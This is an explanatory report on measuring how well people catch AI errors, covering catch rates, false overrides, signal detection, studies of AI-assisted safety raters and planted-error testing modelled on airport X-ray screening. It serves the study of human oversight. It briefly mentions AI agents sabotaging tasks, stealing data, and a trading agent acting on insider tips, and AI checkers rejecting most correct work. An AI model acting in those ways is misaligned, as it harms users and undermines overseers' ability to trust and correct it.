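# Measuring whether people catch AI errors: catch rates, appropriate overrides and calibrated trust

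## What can be measured when a person checks an AI

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches an AI system's work and steps in when something is wrong. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that a program has already marked, or a programmer approves or refuses the changes that a coding agent proposes (a coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on its own). In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Someone therefore has to show that the person improves the result. Often the person does not, because overseers miss bad outputs, intervene badly, or introduce errors of their own.

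In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people use automation and named two opposite failures, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. A standard example is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for at least a day until they ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and a standard example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the alarming condition is when they decide how sensitive to make the alarm. Rarity matters just as much when people try to detect an AI's mistakes.

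The European Union has since written human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers, lenders and police forces use, into Article 14 of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

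These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. Article 14 is in Chapter III of the Act, and the delay covers most of that chapter's high-risk obligations, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

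Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors caught and no limit on wrong interventions. The only number it gives is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but including little on whether people can realistically do it. Whoever builds, buys or studies the system therefore has to choose the measure.

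### Four outcomes, and two reviewers with the same score

When a person checks an AI output, the output is right or wrong, and the person either accepts it or overrides it by changing or rejecting it. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled (false override) |
| **AI is wrong** | Error missed | Error caught, and corrected if the replacement is right |

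To fill in the table, researchers need to know the right answer. They get it from cases with an established answer, from expert review, or from planted errors, which are mistakes they insert into the work to see whether the person notices. Researchers also have to choose what counts as wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) includes unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones among those an overseer has to detect.

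Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Reviewer A accepts every answer. Reviewer B corrects 60 of the 100 errors but also changes 60 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones. Both end with 900 right answers, so the final score alone doesn't show the difference between them.

| Measure | What it divides | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 90% | 90% |
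| Catch rate | AI errors the person detects ÷ all AI errors | 0% | 60% |
| Correction rate | AI errors the final decision puts right ÷ all AI errors | 0% | 60% |
| False override rate | Right outputs the person changes or rejects ÷ all right outputs | 0% | 6.7% |
| Override rate | All overrides ÷ all cases | 0% | 12% |
| Override appropriateness | Justified overrides ÷ all overrides | undefined | 50% |

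The same counts also measure over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong (100% of errors for A, 40% for B). Under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right (the false override rate). These roughly match what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, though researchers disagree on how to score it. Scoring is difficult partly because a person who accepts a wrong output may have reached the same wrong answer alone, without relying on the AI.

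Measuring trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust follows the AI's actual reliability, requires a measure of trust in addition to these counts. Testing whether the team beats the human alone (augmentation) or the better of human and AI (synergy) also requires recording how each performs alone on the same cases.

Each rate in the table is misleading on its own. The override rate counts all overrides, whether or not they were correct. If an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who correctly overrides only one of them, and nothing else, scores 100% on override appropriateness but misses 99 errors. Conversely, a reviewer can reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting every output.

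An AI checker can catch nearly every error and still reject most of the correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models audit restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the review that exposed the fault. Across 4,551 judgments, they caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when the recommendations came with a detailed account of the steps behind them. On an even mix of correct and faulty work, a checker that catches every error and rejects 96% of the correct work is right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for one that rejects everything unread.

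Chen and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells a signal from noise. It splits performance into sensitivity, how well the observer can tell bad work from good, and the criterion, how much evidence of a problem the observer wants before rejecting. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the same model to people who check AI-assisted work. With H for the share of errors corrected, FA for the share of true statements changed, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

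sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Reviewer B has a d′ of about 1.75 and a c of about 0.62. The positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. Peh and colleagues designed a test with two separate objectives, catching the errors and leaving correct content alone. A candidate must meet both, because scoring only the catches would reward suspicion.

People's criteria can change while their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could use the AI only to explore the evidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw a recommendation declared a theme present on less evidence than the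 unaided group, which changed the kind of mistakes they made. Each person did only ten test trials, so the study could have missed a small difference in accuracy. The experiment is only indirect evidence about catch rates, because participants were looking for themes in a puzzle rather than AI errors, but it shows quite directly that overall accuracy can hide a change in how people make judgments.

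### Detecting an error is not correcting it

Reviewer B's catch rate and correction rate are equal because each question has only two possible answers, so a reviewer who sees that "yes" is wrong knows that the answer is "no". In most work, noticing an error doesn't tell a person how to correct it. For example, a doctor may notice that a drafted message to a patient leaves something out but not know what to add.

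*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages, and that they caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate. Acting on a caught error is a further step, which Gaube and colleagues call intervention and distinguish from monitoring. The person needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be available.

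The share of errors corrected is the share detected multiplied by the share of those that are then corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates mistakes in the main US food-benefit programme, with an AI detecting errors and a person correcting them. It initially assumes that the AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and that a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if either rate was cut to 60%, and 21 did if either was raised to 100%.

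The gap between noticing an error and correcting it can be wide with real reviewers too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They marked disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which shows a fair ability to tell the two apart. When they were then able to revise the ratings, they changed 21% of those the AI got wrong and 17% of those it got right. They didn't act on most of what they had noticed, and researchers who recorded only the final ratings would have concluded that the experts could barely tell good output from bad.

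When there are more than two possible answers, an override can also leave accuracy unchanged by swapping one wrong answer for another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which concerns AI methods that overrule a vote among AI answers, counts these swaps separately from rescues (wrong to right) and regressions (right to wrong). Suppose a reviewer makes 120 overrides on the AI's 1,000 cases: 40 rescues, 30 regressions and 50 swaps. The catch rate is 90%, since 90 of the 100 errors prompted an override, but the correction rate is 40%. Override appropriateness is 75% if a swap counts as justified because the AI was wrong, and 33% if only a right replacement counts, so anyone who reports the figure has to state which definition they used.

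A catch can also be luck, because a generally suspicious reviewer will reject some bad outputs without seeing what is wrong with them. Studies that infer detection from overrides alone can't rule this out. Chen and colleagues checked for it by asking for reasons, and in 98% of the catches the model named the requirement that the recommendation broke.

### How the rates combine into accuracy

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *k* the correction rate and *f* the false override rate. The team gets a case right in two ways. Either the AI is right and the person leaves the answer alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or the AI is wrong and the person puts it right, which happens in a share *k*(1 − *a*). Adding the two gives

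team accuracy = *a* + *k*(1 − *a*) − *f*·*a*

For Reviewer B this is 0.90 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.90. The middle term is what the person adds, and the last term is what the person takes away. Both terms are zero for Reviewer A.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* gives the same accounting in terms of overrides. The change in accuracy equals the override rate times the share of overrides that are rescues minus the share that are regressions. On yes-or-no questions those two shares add up to one, so the person improves accuracy exactly when override appropriateness is above 50%. Where swaps (replacing one wrong answer with another) are possible, the person can improve accuracy with a lower override appropriateness. The reviewer with 40 rescues and 30 regressions gains ten cases, though only a third of the overrides produced a right answer.

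Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, open up *k* and *f* a little further, for yes-or-no decisions in which a person forms a view, sees the AI's advice, and changes the answer only if the two disagree. If the person's own accuracy is *h* and is independent of the AI's, their formula amounts to

*k* = *h* × (chance of rejecting wrong advice)

*f* = (1 − *h*) × (chance of rejecting right advice)

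To correct an error, the person has to know the right answer and stick with it despite the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues use "hit" to mean following correct advice, while Chen and colleagues use it to mean rejecting an error, so their hit rates measure opposite halves of the table.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the break-even point, the false override rate at which the person's contribution to accuracy is nil:

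*f* = *k*(1 − *a*) / *a*

For a reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors, it falls quickly as the AI improves.

| AI accuracy | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 25.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 15.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

If Reviewer B checks the 99% AI with the same habits, B corrects 6 errors and spoils 66 right answers, so the team scores 93% where the AI alone would have scored 99%. B is as good at the job as before, but there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. This is the base-rate problem that Parasuraman and Riley described for alarms.

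The formula does not predict what *k* and *f* will be when the AI changes, so a reviewer's rates have to be measured again with each new system. The errors a better AI still makes may be subtler, and subtle errors are harder to catch. The experts in *EduPanel* noticed 55% of planted errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

Some checkers fall below the break-even point. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), an AI verifier could overrule the majority vote among several AI-written plans. It corrected 90 wrong choices but changed 175 right ones to wrong ones. When it could overrule only close votes, the best cut-off, chosen with hindsight, raised the number of right choices only from 1,141 to 1,145.

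Accuracy can also rise while fewer of the AI's errors are corrected. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a tie-break arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. Over ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, the tie-break arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate. Compared with people who had AI advice, it produced the right answer 10.4 points more often when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. Both the false override rate and the correction rate therefore fell. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that uses people specifically to catch the AI's errors might reasonably prefer ordinary AI advice, despite its lower accuracy.

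### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Accuracy treats missing an error and wrongly overriding a correct answer as equally bad. Suppose the AI reads scans, its 100 errors are all overlooked tumours, and each false override calls a healthy patient back for a second look. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a needless recall, Reviewer A's 100 misses add up to 1,000 units of harm, while Reviewer B's 40 misses and 60 recalls add up to 460. If a needless recall does ten times as much harm as a missed tumour, A's total is 100 and B's is 640. Both reviewers are 90% accurate, but the harm differs greatly in either case, and which reviewer is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

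If a missed error is *r* times as bad as a spoiled answer, the break-even value of *f* is *r* × *k*(1 − *a*)/*a*, and the person is worth having as long as *f* stays below it. At 99% AI accuracy and with *k* at 0.6, raising *r* from 1 to 10 raises the break-even false override rate from about 0.6% to about 6%.

Signal detection theory turns this into advice on how suspicious a reviewer should be. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold. Leaving aside any separate reward for being right, it is

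threshold = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

The threshold is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is right before the reviewer should override. With a 90% AI and equal costs it is nine. With misses ten times as costly it drops to 0.9. Suppose Reviewer B's sensitivity stays fixed and only the threshold moves. The usual version of the model, with equal bell curves for good and bad outputs, then gives these results:

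| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Right answers spoiled (of 900) | Team accuracy | Cost if a miss counts ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,000 |
| B, as observed | 60 | 60 | 90.0% | 460 |
| B, threshold set for accuracy | 35 | 15 | 92.0% | 665 |
| B, threshold set for cost | 83 | 186 | 79.7% | 356 |

The most accurate version of B catches barely a third of the errors. The version in the last row has the lowest cost but also the lowest accuracy, ten points below the AI on its own. The reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows for B.

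Checking also takes time, which neither accuracy nor the two error costs include. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers checked AI drafts after being told that looking up a line took 3 minutes and a missed error would take up 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes, so full checking saved time on average only when the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewers roughly followed this threshold. In 96% of reviews they looked up either every line or none, and they switched from none to all somewhere between an error rate of 2% and one of 5%. Below 4.5%, Reviewer A's policy of accepting everything takes less time on average than full checking, even though its catch rate is zero.

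## Raters judging AI answers for safety: the same accuracy, fewer errors caught

AI developers pay people to judge their systems' outputs, both to train the systems and to test whether they are safe. These judgements are often hard, so giving raters an AI assistant is an obvious idea. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared raters with and without such an assistant. Overall accuracy was about the same, but on the questions the AI got wrong, raters with the assistant were right far less often.

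The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. In one dataset, raters decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and in another, whether an AI's last message was deceptive. The rest cover sabotage by AI agents, cultural knowledge, facts people can look up, fairness, reasoning puzzles, and which of two replies a user preferred. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. The AI's error rate of about a third therefore partly reflects that choice.

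Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. In the first condition, they worked without AI help. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, without showing its confidence. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest, often none, to the rater. It filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions, so raters were mostly reviewing the model's work.

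### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

Shi and colleagues compare the committee's answer to each question with the answer the model gives by itself. The *opportunity* is the share of all questions on which the humans are right and the model is wrong. The *risk* is the share on which the humans are wrong and the model is right. They also imagine an *oracle*, which picks a correct answer whenever either side has one.

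Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions. Against unassisted committees, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, and the other totals follow from these:

oracle = 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%

humans = 65.3 − 15.5 + 12.7 = 62.5%

both wrong = 100 − 78.0 = 22.0%

If people and Sonnet made unrelated mistakes, people would be right on 62.5% of the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet missed, which is 21.7% of all questions. The actual opportunity was smaller, at 12.7%. Still, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets despite being less accurate overall, so a less accurate judge can be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the model.

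Some of the opportunity is luck. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time. An oracle that picks the right answer whenever either person has it would score 75%, but nobody could build a working system that does this. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which is about choosing between AI models, also notes that the oracle picks in hindsight and that a real chooser cannot exploit random variation in the answers.

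The humans were right on about 37% of the questions the model got wrong, which is the opportunity divided by the model's error rate. If the committee made the final decision, this would be the correction rate, and the committee's error rate on the questions the model got right would be the false override rate.

### What changed when raters had help

Committee accuracy was 62.5% without candidate answers and 61.7% with them. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

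| Per 1,000 questions | Raters alone | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and model both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the model right (risk) | 155 | 107 |
| Only the humans right (opportunity) | 127 | 71 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Human accuracy where the model is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Human accuracy where the model is right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Oracle accuracy | 78.0% | 72.4% |

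Per 1,000 questions, the committees gained 48 right answers where Sonnet was also right and lost 56 where Sonnet was wrong. For an organisation that already has Sonnet's answers, the gains don't offset the losses, so the oracle's score drops by more than five points even though the humans' own accuracy barely changes.

Subtasks had a similar effect, though total accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. Someone who looked only at the total would have called this method an improvement, but while accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini got wrong.

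The averages combine very different results from the individual datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the fairness questions by more than 30 points. In the half of those questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, unassisted committees scored 38% and Sonnet 84%, so committees could gain a lot by following the AI. On the factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. On the robot tasks, help made committees worse at catching unsafe plans but better at recognizing safe ones. Unassisted committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

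Showing raters several candidate answers, which was meant to help them notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong, rarely did so. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the reply-preference questions. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The report was not deceptive according to the answer key, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all answered that it was deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have gone along with the answer despite having doubts.

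### Did the help cause the fall?

Shi and colleagues don't claim that it did. They ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific, where they recruited paid participants, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also very small. Eleven people gave all the unassisted answers on the robot tasks, compared with 43 in the subtask condition, so a few unusually careful people could account for part of the difference there. Shi and colleagues calculated the published intervals for the change in accuracy by resampling the questions but not the raters, so the intervals are too narrow if raters differ a lot.

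The 36.7% is how often unassisted raters answered correctly when Sonnet was wrong. They never saw the AI's answer, so this is also not a catch rate in the ordinary sense. The fall to 20.6% therefore measures how much less often people are right on these questions when they work with AI help. The study didn't test how many errors the same people would catch if they saw an AI answer and had to approve or reject it.

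Shi and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model's standalone answer was right, but the advice raters saw did not always match that answer. On the factual and cultural questions, the standalone models could search the web, while the assistants could not. Raters may have been following bad advice on questions that count as "model right", which could explain much of the 26-point drop on the factual questions.

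The missing search tool can't explain the whole drop in errors caught. Over all 3,957 questions, committees with candidate answers were right on about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors than unassisted committees. In the two affected datasets, unassisted committees were right on at most about 165 of Sonnet's errors, an estimate scaled up from the results by dataset. Even if committees with candidate answers had corrected none of those, some of the drop would have to come from the other six datasets.

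Mistakes in the answer key can bias the comparison by making raters seem to over-rely on the AI. This happens when the key marks a correct AI answer as wrong and a rater agrees with the AI. Shi and colleagues found a likely case among the sabotage transcripts. Raters with help had followed the model in calling a transcript "suspicious", and the key marked them wrong, but the transcript did contain the data theft that the model described.

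An answer key that people write with AI help is even worse. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks, AI suggestions moved people's labels closer to the AI's. When the researchers graded the AI against those labels, its F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by up to 0.56 on some labels. If raters copy an AI error into the key, a catch rate calculated from that key won't count it as an error.

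Before calculating the results above, Shi and colleagues also corrected two data-handling problems that could have misled them. Older responses had given the unassisted committees about seven votes per factual question, compared with about three for the others, and larger committees vote more accurately. Their software had also discarded 25.8% of unassisted replies to the cultural questions because of formatting, but only 0.08% of replies in the subtask condition. This difference alone produced most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions.

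### Evidence without a verdict

In a cleaner test, everyone sees the same AI answers, including known errors, and only the help varies. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, randomly assigning 162 people to three groups. Participants judged answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, one saw the three most relevant passages, and one saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

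The catch rate can be calculated from accuracy and acceptance. Accuracy is right answers accepted plus errors caught, and acceptance is right answers accepted plus errors missed, so accuracy minus acceptance equals errors caught minus errors missed. In the explanation group, this is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7 points. Errors made up 30 points, so the group caught about 12 and missed about 18, a catch rate of about 41%.

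| Help | Accuracy | AI answers accepted | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% | about 2% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but a gap of five points could still be real. The difference in detecting errors was large and significant. People who read explanations also trusted the AI more, even though its answers were no more reliable for them. The explanations were unusually one-sided because Irons and colleagues had told the AI to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. More balanced explanations might do less harm.

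Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated evidence from verdict in more detail. Google DeepMind asked raters to check whether sentences written by its chatbot were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers compared ten groups of raters. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output or two opposing versions of it. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident.

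Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly, against 71.3% for unassisted raters. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and didn't significantly change it where the AI was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). This was the only form of help that improved accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that the quotations can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

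People may also check less when a conclusion is available. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren found that participants used the underlying evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed.

In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Help that suits beginners may need testing again a few months later.

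Not every verdict-like aid reduces corrections. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters an AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The aid helped little where the AI was wrong and raters were most needed, but there was no sign that it made them less accurate.

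### Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's

An organisation could also collect the human and AI answers independently and use a rule to choose between them, which researchers call routing. If a random half of the questions went to Shi and colleagues' unassisted committees, accuracy would be Sonnet's 65.3% plus half the opportunity (questions only the committee gets right) minus half the risk (questions only Sonnet gets right), or 65.3 + 6.35 − 7.75 = 63.9%. That is worse than Sonnet alone, so the rule has to recognise the disagreements in which the human is right.

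Jain and colleagues achieved this on the one task they tested. The AI checker alone was 87.7% accurate. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was 60.5% accurate, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was 71.3% accurate. Handing those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving raters evidence raised it to 91.3%, but people who had already taken part could join that round, so some of the gain may come from practice. With the more practised raters, handing over the low-confidence sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. They also chose the confidence cut-off using the same data they used to measure the gain, which tends to inflate the measured gain.

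The gain shrank on more varied tasks. In Xu and colleagues' study, the opportunity was 8.9%, but routing improved on the AI's 68.9% by only 0.4 points, too little for their study to detect reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Some combinations helped. Pairing Sonnet with unassisted raters gained about one point over Sonnet alone across the test questions, compared with the twelve points the oracle would have gained.

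Rishub Jain led or co-led all three studies, so they are not independent. He now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that exists to build human-AI complementarity, another name for synergy. The weak routing results go against his interest in complementarity, which makes them easier to believe.

Routing fails mainly because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Agreement among the human raters is higher for the right answer 64% of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) describes a similar limit in choosing between AI models, where 21 methods levelled off far below an oracle that always picks the best model.

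The corrections that routing missed were concentrated in the safety tasks. On the robot, deception and sabotage datasets, a rule based on the consistency of repeated answers and two versions of a rule based on the question's content all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available from humans. On the other five datasets, all three missed the same 3% to 4%. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five while the human committee was right. Because the consistency rule uses agreement between answers as a measure of confidence, it kept the AI's answer in all 39.

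## Airport X-ray screening: measuring the catch rate with planted test items

Shi and colleagues could count the errors people missed because their questions had an answer key. Live work usually has none. An airport has a record of the knives its screeners find, but when a screener overlooks one, usually nobody ever finds out. The airport therefore can't calculate a catch rate, which requires both the number of knives found and the total number there were. The total is also unknown when people review an AI's work, because nobody records the mistakes they approve.

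Many airports measure screeners' catch rates with threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), studied its use on cabin baggage at a European airport. The target was to insert an item into 2.9% of images, at a random position in the bag. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checked the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the real bag. Screeners logged in individually, so each planted item added a hit or a miss to the record of the screener who viewed it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

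### What carries over to checking an AI

No AI advised the screeners tested with TIP here, and their machines didn't have automatic explosive detection, so the results can't show how often people catch an AI's errors or how strong automation bias is. Screeners also look for guns, knives and bombs in images, whereas an AI's error may be a plausible sentence that only looks wrong to someone who checks the facts.

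The measurement method does carry over to AI oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong. An organisation can test this as airports do, by planting known errors in the AI's outputs, logging what each reviewer does, and removing the errors before anyone acts on them. It also has to decide how many errors to plant, and to show that people who catch the planted errors also catch real ones.

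### How many planted items a score needs

Suppose a screener catches 14 of 20 planted items, a catch rate of 70%. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 48% to 85%, so the screener could be missing anywhere from about one in seven weapons to half of them.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores separate better screeners from worse ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck, such as who got the easy images. They used 1,199,838 test events from 728 screeners over four years. For each six-month period, they randomly split each person's events into two halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed. About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for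 comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of items. If *r*₁ is the reliability of the current test and *k* is how many times longer the new test is, the new reliability is

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Solving for *k* gives

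*k* = *r*₂ (1 − *r*₁) / (*r*₁ (1 − *r*₂))

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2) = 1.71 times as many items, or 171 instead of 100. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.86 times as many, or 386. The formula assumes that the extra items resemble the original ones, and its predictions closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured.

| Planted items per person | Reliability | 95% interval around a 70% catch rate | Images needed if 2.9% contain a planted item |
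|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 48% to 85% | about 690 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 60% to 78% | about 3,400 |
| 171 | 0.80 | 63% to 76% | about 5,900 |
| 386 | 0.90 | 65% to 74% | about 13,300 |

Many people who check AI outputs take longer than airport screeners to get through thousands of items. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, with errors planted in 2.9% of them, would need about 69 working days to see 100 planted errors and more than a year to see 386. Even 100 may be too few for such work. Peh and colleagues note that in tests of practical performance, people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so a reliable score requires many tasks.

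An organisation that only wants the catch rate of its whole staff needs far fewer planted errors per person. If 50 reviewers each see 20 planted errors and together catch 700 of the 1,000, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 67% to 73%, or somewhat wider if the reviewers differ a lot.

The reliability of the airport's scores fell over the four years. In the first half-year, 93 events were enough for a reliability of 0.7. In the eighth, it took 189, and a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw. The average catch rate had risen, so most scores were bunched near the top (a ceiling effect). Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the planted images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

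Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had seen signs of the same problem. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners who caught nearly everything, scores from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who had harder test images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The harder images were also more uniform, with each bomb always in the same place in the same bag, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

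A score with low reliability can still be useful. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the error in individual screeners' scores shrank over time, but the differences between screeners shrank faster, so reliability fell. The scores became worse for deciding whom to retrain but better for estimating how many planted items each screener catches.

### Whether planted items predict real catches

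Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. The researchers report 1,184 covert tests in their abstract and analysis section but 1,194 in their description of the sample. Their counts by type of item add up to 1,483, which they don't explain.

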